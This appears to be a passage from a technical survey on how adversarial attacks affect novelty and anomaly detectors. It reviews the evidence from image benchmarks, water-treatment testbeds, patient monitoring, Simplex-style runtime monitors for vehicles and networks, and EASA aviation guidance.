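The main tests used 40-step PGD attacks. The table shows results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of novel images. The attacker altered only the novel images. The first score is the largest softmax probability. The second, fDBD, estimates an input's distance from the boundaries between classes.

| Detector | AUROC, ε = 2/255 | AUROC, ε = 4/255 | AUROC, ε = 8/255 | FPR95, ε = 8/255 |
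|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 57.81% | 25.06% | 3.76% | 99.99% |
| Softmax probability with ROSS | 77.65% | 69.98% | 52.65% | 89.83% |
| fDBD | 69.51% | 43.52% | 17.86% | 99.64% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 81.02% | 74.58% | 58.81% | 81.99% |

At 8/255, ROSS raised AUROC by a large margin, but only to around 50%, which is no better than guessing. The detectors had rated altered novel images as more familiar than the familiar ones, and with ROSS they could barely tell the two apart. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the better of the two detectors still accepted more than 80% of altered novel ones. On CIFAR-100, no version of ROSS had an AUROC above 45% at this budget. The results at 2/255 are much more useful, although fDBD with ROSS still accepted about half of the altered images.

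ROSS resists false rejection about as well as false acceptance. When the attacker altered familiar images by up to 8/255, fDBD with ROSS had an AUROC of 59.1%, almost the same as in the table. This supports Stoica and colleagues' claim that ROSS avoids the one-sided weakness of ODIN and PRO, at least against the attacks they used.

More noise makes the score harder to attack but also hides the information the detector needs. The next table shows the AUROC of ROSS with GEN as the underlying score:

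| Standard deviation of noise | No attack | Novel inputs altered, ε = 4/255 | Novel inputs altered, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1, which raised FPR95 without an attack to 45.8%, from 32.2% at the lowest noise level. They describe the loss on unaltered inputs as minimal, but it is substantial for a system that rarely faces an attacker. At 0.25, the detector already performs so poorly without an attack that an attack can do little further damage.

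ROSS added little delay in the test because the graphics card processed all 25 copies together. On this mid-range card, the softmax score took 9.6 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and ROSS took 11.43. The increase could be much larger for bigger images, or on a vehicle's processor with no spare capacity. Using five copies would reduce the computation, and the AUROC with five was within about a point of that with 25.

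### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An experiment on an add-on defence can easily attack the wrong target, because an ordinary attack ignores the added part unless the experimenter adapts the attack to include it. Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2017, when Carlini and Wagner published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, on bypassing ten detection methods. Recent work such as *Learning to Verify* still cites that paper.

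In an adaptive evaluation, the attack has to target the whole system's decision. If the defence uses random noise, the attack must succeed across many random draws, since a change that defeats one draw may fail on the next. Researchers therefore average the search direction over several draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. If a step in the defence gives the search no usable direction, they replace that step with a smooth approximation.

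In their main tests, Stoica and colleagues attacked the underlying score instead of ROSS. They argue that the underlying score gives the search a clearer direction, whereas averaging over noise gives unreliable estimates. They also cite earlier work that found no advantage in averaging unless the noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.5.

They report one adaptive test in an appendix, at 4/255 and with five noisy copies. The adaptive attack did less damage than the ordinary one, leaving ROSS with an AUROC about three points higher and an FPR95 about seven points lower. They take this as evidence that their main results are not too optimistic, but it also suggests that the adaptive search was weak. An attacker with full knowledge can use the ordinary attack whenever it works better, so extra knowledge should never help the defender. A stronger adaptive attack might lower ROSS's results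 substantially, as happened with TriScore, whose results looked respectable until Gursoy and Mansard attacked the detector itself.

Stoica and colleagues also tested attacks limited to submitting inputs and observing the results. Within a budget of 8/255, these attacks could not reliably degrade the ROSS score. This is encouraging for systems whose internals stay secret, but it doesn't replace the missing adaptive test at 8/255 with all 25 copies.

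An AUROC from one random draw per image also doesn't measure how well a random defence withstands repeated attempts. If a detector draws new noise for each submission and refuses an altered image nine times out of ten, an attacker who can submit that image 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it accepted at least once. A fair test of a random defence should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets. A guard at a staffed door may intervene after two or three refusals, but an online service may allow thousands of attempts.

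### What median smoothing can guarantee

Chiang and colleagues showed in 2020, for object detection, that taking a median over noisy copies can also provide a robustness certificate. ROSS uses the same median, but Stoica and colleagues claim only empirical resistance. A calculation shows why a certificate would not help them at their larger budgets.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of *r*. The distributions of noisy copies of the original and altered images then overlap by an amount that depends only on *r*/σ. If a share *p* of the original's copies score above some level, the share for the altered image is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *r*/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal value is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

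The median of the altered image's scores therefore can't exceed the Φ(*r*/σ) quantile of the original's scores. For *r* = σ, this is the 84th percentile. If a novel image's noisy scores have a median of 0.50 and an 84th percentile of 0.62, no change of length σ can raise the median above 0.62, so a detector with a threshold of 0.70 is certain to refuse the image. The bound doesn't depend on how the classifier works. It would also apply to ROSS at the *S*₉₅ threshold, where the decision depends only on the median.

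The bound is very weak for changes as large as 8/255 per colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255, about 1.74. If the noise of 0.1 is on the same scale as the pixels, that distance is more than 17 standard deviations. The bound then guarantees only that the median will not exceed a level that the original image's noisy scores would pass about once in 10⁶⁷ draws. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the same change to each value would give a distance of about 122 standard deviations.

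Even much smaller budgets are hard to certify, because the detector has to estimate the percentile from a limited number of copies. With 25 copies, the highest score is an upper limit, at 95% confidence, only for percentiles up to about the 89th. The detector can then certify ℓ2 changes of up to about 0.12, equivalent to changing every colour value by less than 0.6/255. Using 10,000 copies would raise this to only about 1.6/255. Certifying 8/255 with that many copies would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the brightness range, and ROSS had already lost most of its ability to detect novelty at 0.25.

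ROSS may still work at 8/255. The bound has to hold for every possible classifier, including the worst, and a real classifier may do much better. But anyone relying on ROSS at that budget is relying on attack tests, and the weak adaptive search makes those tests less convincing.

### A few-shot detector with trained and untrained parts

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2026) tests an add-on more thoroughly. Its detector inspects products using only a few photographs of normal ones for reference. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, without retraining it. DINOv2 divides each photograph into 1,024 patches and represents each one with 384 numbers. The detector stores the patches from the normal photographs and measures how far each patch of a new photograph is from the nearest stored one. The 1% of patches farthest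 from their nearest stored patch determine the score for the whole image.

This search for the nearest patch gives an ordinary attack poor guidance, because a small change can switch which stored patch is nearest. A failed attack could therefore have made the detector look robust. To avoid this, Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network, the DistanceProbe, to predict the distances and used its predictions to guide the attack. Under this attack, the undefended detector's AUROC fell far below 50% on all three inspection datasets.

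PatchShift, one of the two added defences, needs no training. It moves the image by a few random pixels before DINOv2 divides it into patches. It makes eight views this way and takes the median score for each patch. An attacker fits a change to one grid of patches, so shifting the image can disrupt the attack.

The other defence, FeaturePurifier, is a small network that corrects the numbers DINOv2 produces for each patch. Khan and Krawczyk train it on the normal photographs and on noisy and attacked copies of them. They train it to turn the numbers from a disturbed copy back into those from the original, and to leave the numbers from undisturbed photographs unchanged. FeaturePurifier is therefore an adversarially trained add-on to DINOv2.

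The table shows the AUROC for whole images with four normal photographs and an attack budget of 8/255. The attacker altered images of both normal and defective products, which is a harsher test than altering only one kind.

| Condition | MVTec-AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 97.5% | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| Undefended, ordinary attack | 25.8% | 24.9% | 32.1% |
| Defended, no attack | 97.7% | 89.5% | 76.3% |
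| Defended, ordinary attack | 76.2% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| Defended, adaptive attack | 67.1% | 62.5% | 55.4% |

The adaptive attack accounted for every part of the defence and averaged its search over ten random shifts. On MVTec-AD, it lowered the detector's score by nine points more than the ordinary attack did. Khan and Krawczyk also ran the ordinary attack at 16/255, which gave 67.0%, so adapting the attack to the defence helped the attacker about as much as doubling the allowed perturbation.

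On VisA, the adaptive attack was slightly weaker than the ordinary one, so 61.8% is the better estimate of the damage there. Khan and Krawczyk conclude from the adaptive results that the defence does more than mislead the search. That seems too strong, because the search presumably still needed an approximation of the nearest-patch step, and a better approximation might do more damage. Still, the adaptive results are stronger evidence than an ordinary attack alone would provide, and in them the defended detector scores well above the undefended one on all three datasets.

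Separate tests of the two parts showed that nearly all the benefit for deciding whether to accept or refuse a product came from FeaturePurifier, the trained part. Under the ordinary attack on MVTec-AD, PatchShift alone had an AUROC of 53.7%, FeaturePurifier alone 78.4%, and the combination 76.2%. On VisA, the corresponding figures were 46.5%, 62.5% and 61.8%. PatchShift mainly helped the system to locate defects within an image.

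The defence also worked better with more normal photographs. On MVTec-AD under the ordinary attack, the defended AUROC was 65.1% with one photograph and 82.6% with eight. But the defence also relied on 50 other normal photographs. Khan and Krawczyk used these to train the DistanceProbe, with which they made the attacked copies that FeaturePurifier learns from. A factory that had only four photographs would need another way to make those copies.

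Another of their tests is much weaker than it looks. AUROC with the defence was 93.6% on MVTec-AD under an ℓ2 attack, but the attack's budget was only 64/255, about 0.25. On images of this size, the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 distance of about 24, roughly a hundred times as large. The high score is therefore weak evidence of resistance to larger ℓ2 changes.

### Comparing built-in and add-on defences

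Studies of add-ons mostly compare them with other add-ons. Gursoy and Mansard treat detectors that need retraining as out of scope. Stoica and colleagues mention two adversarially trained methods, ALOE and ATOM, but do not test ROSS against them. They accept that such methods may still be better against stronger attacks.

Figures from separate papers do not reliably fill the gap, because the studies trained their networks differently and only the built-in methods faced an attack on the network's defended output. In the tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, also with CIFAR-10, 40-step attacks and a budget of 8/255, ALOE had an AUROC of 59.0% and HALO 79.6% when the attacker altered novel inputs. ROSS with fDBD had 58.8% in a separate study, which seems to put it level with ALOE and far behind HALO. Because ROSS did not face an attack on the network's defended output, its figure is more likely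 to be too high than too low.

Khan and Krawczyk compared their add-on defence with PatchGuard, whose developers trained the whole detector against attacks. They used the ordinary attack at 8/255 for both. The add-on had the higher AUROC on MVTec-AD (76.2% versus 68.3%), but PatchGuard had the higher AUROC on VisA (75.8% versus 61.8%) and MPDD (70.6% versus 59.4%).

The add-on's lead over PatchGuard on MVTec-AD probably depends on the attack. The adaptive attack reduced the add-on to 67.1%, slightly below PatchGuard's result under the ordinary attack. PatchGuard may also do worse against an attack designed for it, but an ordinary attack can use its trained network's outputs directly, so it is less likely to miss a weakness. PatchGuard also learned from the full set of normal photographs, while the add-on had only a few but could draw on what DINOv2 had already learned. On MPDD, PatchGuard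 was 9.5 points better even without an attack, so much of its lead there may have nothing to do with resistance.

Khan and Krawczyk also tested COBRA, another built-in method, but attacked it at only 2/255. Its AUROC was 75.1% on MVTec-AD and 73.8% on VisA. The add-on did well to reach 76.2% on MVTec-AD at four times that budget. It scored lower than COBRA on VisA, but because the budgets differed, we can't tell from this which method is more resistant. Training against attacks doesn't guarantee success on such photographs either, as RODEO's poor result on MVTec-AD showed.

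Azizmalayeri and colleagues also attacked both kinds of defence. Their own adversarially trained detector succeeded, which favours building resistance in. But earlier detectors designed to resist attack failed, so building it in badly gains little.

A different approach is to apply the same scores to ordinary and hardened networks, which separates the effect of the training from the effect of the score. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports tests of mainstream detectors with and without adversarial training. However, the results are averages over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. An average can hide a disastrous weakness. A detector with an AUROC of 95% without an attack, 80% under four attacks and 0% under the fifth would average 69%. It would rank above a detector with 65% in all six conditions, even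 though any attacker with a choice would use the fifth attack.

None of these studies meets all the conditions for a fair comparison. Such a comparison would use one network design and one set of training data to test four versions: the ordinary network, the ordinary network with the add-on, the hardened network, and the hardened network with the add-on. The fourth is important because the two kinds of defence may work well together or interfere with each other. The experimenters would test all four on the same novel inputs with the same attack budgets. They would put equal effort into designing a separate adaptive attack for each version, and report the most damaging result. They would also report the detection of unaltered novel inputs, the classifier's accuracy, and the extra training and delay each defence requires.

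The evidence so far therefore leans towards defences that involve training against attacks, though not necessarily retraining the whole model. FeaturePurifier provided most of the robustness in its system while DINOv2 stayed unchanged, and ProoD similarly places its certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier. The untrained methods offer less protection, since ROSS is useful at small attack budgets but close to chance at 8/255, and PatchShift alone was also close to chance.

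A team that chooses an add-on can still plan for security from the start. Before buying a model, it can specify that the supplier must provide class probabilities and inner-layer values, that the processor must handle 25 copies of each image within the time allowed, and that someone must set aside familiar images to calibrate the threshold. If the team trains its own classifier, it can include noisy images in the training data, which is likely to reduce the harm done later by the noise from smoothing. These choices are easy to make at the start of a project, but some become impossible once the team has signed a contract for a model that returns only a label.

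## Evidence from industrial, medical and vehicle systems

Most of the experiments so far used photographs, where a wrong answer harms nobody. In a water plant, a glucose monitor or an aircraft, a decision about an input leads to a physical action. These systems usually have other safeguards, so an attacker may have to get past several checks. Designers can also build the system so that fooling the detector is not enough to cause harm.

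### Water treatment and distribution

In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked detectors for two working water testbeds in Singapore. SWaT purifies about five gallons a minute using the same processes as a full-size plant, and WADI distributes water to consumer tanks.

The detectors were trained on data from days of normal operation. Each uses a neural network to predict every sensor's next reading from the last few readings. It then subtracts a small allowance from the gap between the prediction and the actual reading, and adds the result to a running total. If a reading is off by 0.9 every second and the allowance is 0.5, the total grows by 0.4 a second and passes an alarm threshold of 1.8 after five seconds. If an attacker narrows the gap to 0.5, the total never grows and no alarm sounds.

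The attacker in this study is an insider who knows everything about the detector and can falsify the data passing between the plant's equipment and its controllers. The attacker narrows the gaps to hide sabotage while it is happening (false acceptance), or widens them during normal operation to cause false alarms (false rejection). In the table, recall is the share of sabotaged records that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged records that were sabotaged.

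| What the attacker altered | SWaT accuracy | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | WADI accuracy | WADI precision | WADI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% | 96% | 86% | 71.4% | 62% | 70% |
| Sensors by 1% | 52.4% | 62% | 53% | 52.9% | 43% | 65% |
| Sensors by 10% | 48.8% | 65% | 58% | 49.9% | 42% | 67% |
| Sensors by 1%, plus valves and pumps | 51.9% | 52% | 50% | 33.3% | 34% | 96% |
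| Sensors by 10%, plus valves and pumps | 28.8% | 12% | 84% | 32.2% | 33% | 95% |

Accuracy combines the attacker's two goals, so recall and precision are more informative. Altering SWaT's sensor readings by 1% raised the share of sabotaged records that the detector missed from 14% to 47%. On WADI, falsifying the valve and pump data as well as the sensor readings made the detector catch more sabotage than before, but accuracy fell because two in three alarms were false. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the alterations can push a reading out of its permitted range and the researchers recalculated each time which records counted as sabotaged.

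SWaT also has a rule checker with 23 fixed rules about how the equipment should behave. One requires a certain valve to be open 12 seconds after the water in a tank falls to a given level. The checker caught 88% of the altered records, and the neural detector was 86% accurate on those it missed. But the attacker could see whether a record passed the checker, and used this to search for valve and pump values that broke no rules. The detector's accuracy then fell to 39.6%. The rule checker read the same falsified data as the neural detector, so it did not provide an independent source of information.

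As a defence, Jia and colleagues trained extra classifiers to recognise altered records. A neural network trained on 10% sensor alterations did no better than guessing on 1% alterations to SWaT's sensors. They conclude that such defences are hard to build without details of the attack. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave more encouraging results. When trained on the smallest alterations, it was at least 99% accurate at every level of alteration on both testbeds. However, nobody designed an attack to evade it. In a plant that records its state every second, falsely flagging even 1% of normal records would also mean 864 false alarms a day.

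The researchers altered recorded data, so the falsified readings did not affect how the pumps ran. They left open whether their attack could make a running plant break down, and they note that both testbeds are smaller than industrial systems. The study dates from 2021, and newer detectors may behave differently.

### Patient monitoring

A medical detector has to allow for differences between patients. If some people's glucose is often high, a detector trained on everyone may accept a falsified high reading as normal. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by training the detector only on data from patients whose readings an attack changes least.

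The experiments used three sets of patient records. One covers 12 people with type 1 diabetes, and the others cover about 13,000 and 40,000 hospital patients. In each case, a detector screens the measurements before they reach a neural network that makes a prediction (future glucose levels, death or sepsis). The attacker can alter one measurement (glucose, pacemaker rate or heart rate) on its way from the sensor to an app. The false values must be physically plausible. For example, the attacker could report that a fasting patient's glucose is between 125 and 499 mg/dL, where 125 is the top of the normal range. The app could then recommend insulin that the patient doesn't need.

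ROAST first simulates the attack on every patient and scores its effect at each moment by squaring the change in the reading. Raising glucose from 110 to 130 scores 400, and raising it to 200 scores 8,100. ROAST then sorts the patients into two groups by how their scores develop over time. It also multiplies each score by a weight for the variable's medical importance, but this cannot affect the grouping because only one variable is altered in each dataset. ROAST trains the detector on the lower-scoring group, which contains three of the 12 patients in the diabetes data, and adds attacked copies of their readings as outliers.

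Elnawawy and colleagues compared ROAST with training on the normal readings of all patients. In the black-box tests, ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% in relative terms, but one of the nine combinations of detector and dataset gained 89.8% and accounts for more than half of that average. In the white-box tests, which used a simple one-step attack, the average gain was 3.9%. ROAST also beat training on a random group of patients of the same size in the black-box tests, so the choice of patients itself contributed to the gain there.

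Across all the datasets, attacks and five types of detector, average recall for the more vulnerable patients rose from 65% to 71%, about the same as for the others, even though most patients were left out of training. The detectors still missed nearly three in ten altered readings.

Precision held up in eight of the nine black-box combinations and fell by 5% in the other. Under the white-box attack, precision fell from 60% to 39% for the detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours. It stayed at about 54% for the one-class support vector machine, so almost half of that detector's alarms were false with or without ROAST.

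The researchers didn't tune the detectors, and most had a threshold in the middle of the training scores. When the training data are all normal, that threshold flags about half of all normal readings. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes would then cause about 144 false alarms a day. The experiments therefore compare ways of choosing training data and don't show how well a product ready for patients would work.

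ROAST cut detector training time by 88.3% on average, excluding the time needed to simulate the attacks. For the diabetes data, the simulation took about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours in all. It shortened training of the most complex detector by 22 minutes, so that detector would have to be trained about 14 times to save as much time as the simulation took. A clinic would also have to repeat the simulation when patients or attacks change.

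The most serious limitation is that every attack targeted only the prediction network. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the detector could lower its recall, especially for the neural detectors, but leave testing this to future work. TriScore's performance fell sharply under an adaptive attack, which shows how much such knowledge can matter. Even without it, a stronger multi-step attack reduced ROAST's average recall to 62%, below the 65% achieved by detectors trained on all patients with attacked examples.

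### Vehicles and the record of real attacks

None of these vehicle studies shows how a vehicle's novelty monitor would cope with a physical or camera-level attack, which would be the most relevant experiment. Sehwag and colleagues fooled a sign classifier with printed objects, but in an experiment without a novelty detector. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a monitored rover with a camera and a laser scanner, but left out-of-distribution detection, a possible input to the monitor, to future work. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, attacked the camera images of a simulated aircraft, but their defence does not check whether inputs are novel.

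None of the industrial, medical or vehicle studies documents a real adversary attacking a novelty detector in service. The closest case is the commercial phishing-page detector described by NIST, which faced real attackers but was designed to recognise phishing rather than novelty.

The absence of recorded incidents is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The studies were experiments, not surveys of incidents, and operators have reasons not to disclose security failures. When an attack succeeds in getting an input falsely accepted, the detector also raises no alarm, so an investigator may blame the classifier or a faulty sensor. But the attacks may in fact be rare because attackers prefer easier methods, as Lai and Spring suggest. Without a record of incidents, nobody can say how often a detector will face an attack, so the case for a security requirement has to rest on what an attacker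 could do and how much harm would follow.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

One way to limit the harm is to assume from the start that the neural network will sometimes be wrong. In the Simplex arrangement, which control engineers introduced in the 1990s, a complex controller does the normal work, a simple backup controller can keep the system safe, and a monitor switches control between them. The safety proof has to cover only the backup and the monitor, both of which can be small.

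The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose a vehicle must not come within 2 metres of a wall and needs 5 metres to brake. If the monitor switches when the wall is 4 metres away, the vehicle is still outside the forbidden zone, but the backup cannot brake in time to keep it out. The monitor has to switch at least 7 metres from the wall, plus whatever distance the vehicle covers while the monitor processes its input.

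Nesti and colleagues run the neural network on an ordinary operating system and put the monitor and backup in a separate part of the same computer. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath both operating systems, keeps the two parts apart, so malicious software that takes over the network's side can't simply switch off the monitor. They tested this setup on the rover and on a pendulum that has to stay balanced, and report that the backup prevented failures caused by the learned controllers.

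The rover's monitor checks physical limits, such as speed and the distance to obstacles. Its designers could add a novelty detector that also triggers the switch to the backup. If the detector wrongly accepted an input, the checks on physical limits would still work.

Perception Simplex applies the same idea to obstacle detection in cars. Its safety layer, described in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), uses a conventional laser-scanning method instead of a neural network. The method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the equipment. With *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 metres, for example, it can't miss a half-metre object 20 metres away. Altering the camera image doesn't affect this guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the existence of obstacles, so it doesn't protect against a classifier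 misclassifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### GUARDIAN's bounds on the true position

In GUARDIAN's main test, a simulated aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from small camera images, and a controller uses these estimates to steer towards the centreline. An attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.021, about 5/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

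When the aircraft is 8 metres left of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the controller normally turns the wheel 5.9 degrees to the right. If the attack makes the network report a position 3 metres right of the centreline instead, the controller turns the wheel 2.2 degrees to the left and steers the aircraft towards the edge.

GUARDIAN does not try to decide whether an attack is under way. At each step, it does the following:

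1. It considers every image within the attacker's budget of the one received. The true image must be among them.
2. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's estimate over all those images, using a tighter relative of the interval bounds behind GOOD.
3. It widens the bounds by the largest error the network makes without an attack. The true position must lie inside the result.
4. It lets the controller's command through only if the aircraft would remain recoverable from every position within the bounds, even under the worst allowed disturbance. Otherwise, it substitutes the command with the best worst case.

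If the bounds run from 5.5 to 9.1 metres left of the centreline, the filter may have to command a hard right turn even though the aircraft could be well inside the runway. This makes the motion less smooth but keeps the aircraft safe wherever it actually is within those bounds.

In the simulation, the unprotected aircraft left the runway under attack and the protected one stayed on it. For a few metres, GUARDIAN's bounds extended beyond the runway's edge, but turning hard right was still safe from every position the aircraft could actually have been in. Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 paths consistent with the observations, and all stayed on the runway. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds between commands.

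The guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within the assumed budget and one steering direction is safe for all the dangerous positions within the bounds. No such direction exists if the bounds include positions near both the left and right edges. The computation needed to prepare the filter grows exponentially with the number of quantities describing the vehicle, and the images had only 8 × 16 pixels.

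GUARDIAN also needs a limit on the network's ordinary error, which its builders measure after training. If the aircraft meets snow or an unfamiliar runway, that limit may no longer hold, and the true position may lie outside the bounds even if nobody has altered the image. GUARDIAN can tolerate small alterations to familiar scenes, but a separate mechanism has to recognise unfamiliar ones.

### When the attacker corrupts the monitor's own measurements

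A monitor is only as reliable as the measurements it reads. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks how many measurements an attacker can falsify before a Simplex-style arrangement loses its guarantee. The example is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells. Some measurements come from handsets, which an attacker may own, and others come from counters inside the base stations.

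Suppose a tank must stay below 80 degrees, and its two thermometers read 60 and 95. If an attacker may control one of them, the monitor can't tell whether the tank is safe. If a third thermometer also reads 95, the monitor can conclude that the tank is too hot, because at most one reading can be false. In general, withstanding *q* false thermometers takes at least 2*q* + 1 thermometers in total.

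Al-Eryani extends this to systems whose sensors measure different things. A plant is observable if its measurements over time determine its state. To withstand an attacker who controls *q* channels, the plant must stay observable after any 2*q* channels are removed. The number is 2*q* because the monitor has to distinguish between two explanations, each involving a different set of *q* compromised channels. But the remaining channels only need to determine the quantities that matter for safety, so the condition can be weaker than full observability.

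Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient if measurements have no random noise and the monitor intervenes only after the system has left a defined trigger region. The proof that it is necessary also assumes that the attacker can influence the learned controller enough to push the system in a direction the monitor can't detect.

Earlier analyses allowed for monitor errors but treated them as random. If a monitor misses danger 1% of the time and each miss is independent, it misses three times in a row about once in a million. An attacker's falsifications don't follow these odds. When the condition fails, the attacker can make a safe history and a dangerous one produce identical measurements, and no monitor that reads only those measurements can tell them apart, however much data or computing power it has. Al-Eryani writes that an attack turns failure "from a rate into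 a discontinuity". With three thermometers, for example, one false reading does no harm, but two can defeat the monitor completely.

The simulated network had six cells and eight measurement channels, two of them trusted, and the load had to stay within 1 unit of its target. The network could tolerate one corrupted channel. Al-Eryani let the attacker corrupt two channels and compared five monitors.

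| How the monitor decides | Largest deviation | Left the safe region | Switched to backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts one consistent estimate, which the attacker selects | 52.9 | Step 16 | Never |
| Uses an ordinary best-fit estimate | 0.770 | No | Step 14 |
| Switches whenever the measurements are ambiguous | 0.228 | No | Step 5 |
| Considers every consistent state and acts on the worst | 0.580 | No | Step 13 |
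| Does the same, but with an out-of-date estimate | 18.5 | Step 16 | Step 18 |

Acting on the worst consistent state kept the system safe and let the learned controller run longer than switching to the backup at the first ambiguity. This approach can keep the system safe even when the observability condition fails, but service is then lost. If safe and dangerous states look the same, the monitor has to treat the system as dangerous and may keep it on the backup permanently. The protection also assumes that the attacker controls no more channels than the monitor allows for.

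Noise can cause the same loss of service. With total noise *v*, the consistent states can differ in the safety quantity by up to 2*v*/γ, where γ measures how clearly the uncorrupted channels reveal a change in that quantity. In the example, γ was 0.913. The learned controller was meant to run freely up to a deviation of 0.20, and the monitor switched at 0.30, leaving a gap of 0.10. Noise of 0.03 creates an uncertainty of 0.066, which is smaller than the gap. Noise of 0.1 raises the uncertainty to 0.219, which exceeds the gap, so the monitor may switch when nothing is wrong.

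Adding a third trusted counter let the network tolerate false data on all six handset channels, because the three counters were enough to determine its state. Attackers and defenders both need an accurate model of the network. A 1% error in the attacker's model exposed the falsifications in 92% of trials. With an error of only 0.14% in the defender's model, a standard calculation gave the number of corrupted channels the network could tolerate as three, when the true number was one.

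These results come from a simplified, simulated network with a fixed set of corrupted channels, and Al-Eryani's claims concern the mechanisms rather than the exact numbers. They do not transfer directly to a novelty detector that faces small changes to an image. The sudden failure occurs because the attacker can write any value on a corrupted channel. When Al-Eryani instead limited how far each handset channel could move, the system tolerated changes of up to about 0.13 on all of them at once, much like resistance within a perturbation budget. An attacker who can replace the whole camera image is closer to the unlimited case. A novelty detector and a classifier that both read that camera then have only falsified data, as SWaT's two checkers did.

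### What a safe fallback costs

Switching to a backup based on worst-case assumptions protects the system but lets an attacker trigger the switch. Al-Eryani concedes that an attacker who can drive the system to the edge of the trigger region can force it onto the backup at any time. If a novelty detector controls the switch, an attacker can do this more directly with a false rejection attack.

If a machine stops for half an hour after each refusal, and ordinary false alarms stop it once a week, it loses 26 hours a year, which its owner may accept. An attacker who can trigger a refusal every time the machine restarts can keep it stopped all year. A limit on the false-alarm rate in normal use does not limit the downtime an attacker can cause. On SWaT, the strongest alterations reduced precision from 96% to 12%, so if a plant had shut down on every alarm, most of its shutdowns would have been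 unnecessary.

Perception Simplex can override the neural network only by bringing the car to a full stop, which may be dangerous in fast traffic. Bansal and colleagues report that this conservative approach can reduce performance substantially even when the network has no faults. Their Synergistic Simplex first sends the violated safety limit back to the network and requests another plan, and it stops the car only if the new plan also fails. This should help with occasional mistakes but may help less under a sustained attack, because the altered input could make the second plan fail too.

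Their design also lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection, on the grounds that lane and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. That argument is reasonable for random faults, but both may use the same sensor, so one altered input could cause errors in both.

Designers can make the switch harder to abuse by basing it on measurements that are difficult to falsify. Perception Simplex detects obstacles with a laser scanner, so changing camera pixels alone should not make its safety layer detect one, though a real box in the road still would. Al-Eryani tested a similar attack, in which the attacker added real traffic to the network without falsifying anything. The monitor's measurements were accurate and it switched correctly. The backup kept the network within its limits with two extra sessions per period, but not with five.

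A milder fallback, such as slowing down or asking a person to check, makes each forced switch less disruptive, provided it still keeps the system safe. Designers also have to decide when the complex controller may take over again. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. If the complex controller returns as soon as one input looks familiar, an attacker can make the system switch back and forth. Requiring a longer run of normal readings before it returns prevents this but prolongs every interruption the attacker causes.

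## What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Hardened detectors and safe fallbacks cost money, and companies often pay for them only when an authority, a customer or a standard requires them. Four questions help to judge how close a text comes to requiring an attack-resistant detector. Is the text binding? Does it name evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a model err? Does it require the system to notice inputs from outside its operational design domain? Does it require the component that notices them to withstand attack?

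Aviation has the most detailed guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, has published objectives for machine learning since 2021.

### EASA's objectives on attacks

Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* (March 2024) covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA calls it a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, so it is not binding. However, EASA may refer to it in the documents that set the terms for certifying a particular product.

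Three of the objectives concern information security:

- **IS-01:** the applicant (the company seeking approval) identifies the security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning.
- **IS-02:** the applicant documents how it will reduce those risks.
- **IS-03:** the applicant verifies that the measures work.

Under IS-01, EASA names evasion, poisoning (altering data to change how a model behaves) and "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker submits crafted inputs and studies the outputs. It warns that an oracle attack can help an attacker prepare an evasion attack. Sehwag and colleagues' attack on a content-moderation service worked similarly.

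For evasion tests, IS-03 refers to another objective, LM-13, which covers the robustness of the trained model. EASA suggests three kinds of test case for LM-13: rare conditions inside the design domain, such as snow or fog; inputs from outside the training distribution; and adversarial cases. It does not suggest combining the last two by altering a novel input until the system accepts it, although this test matters most for false acceptance.

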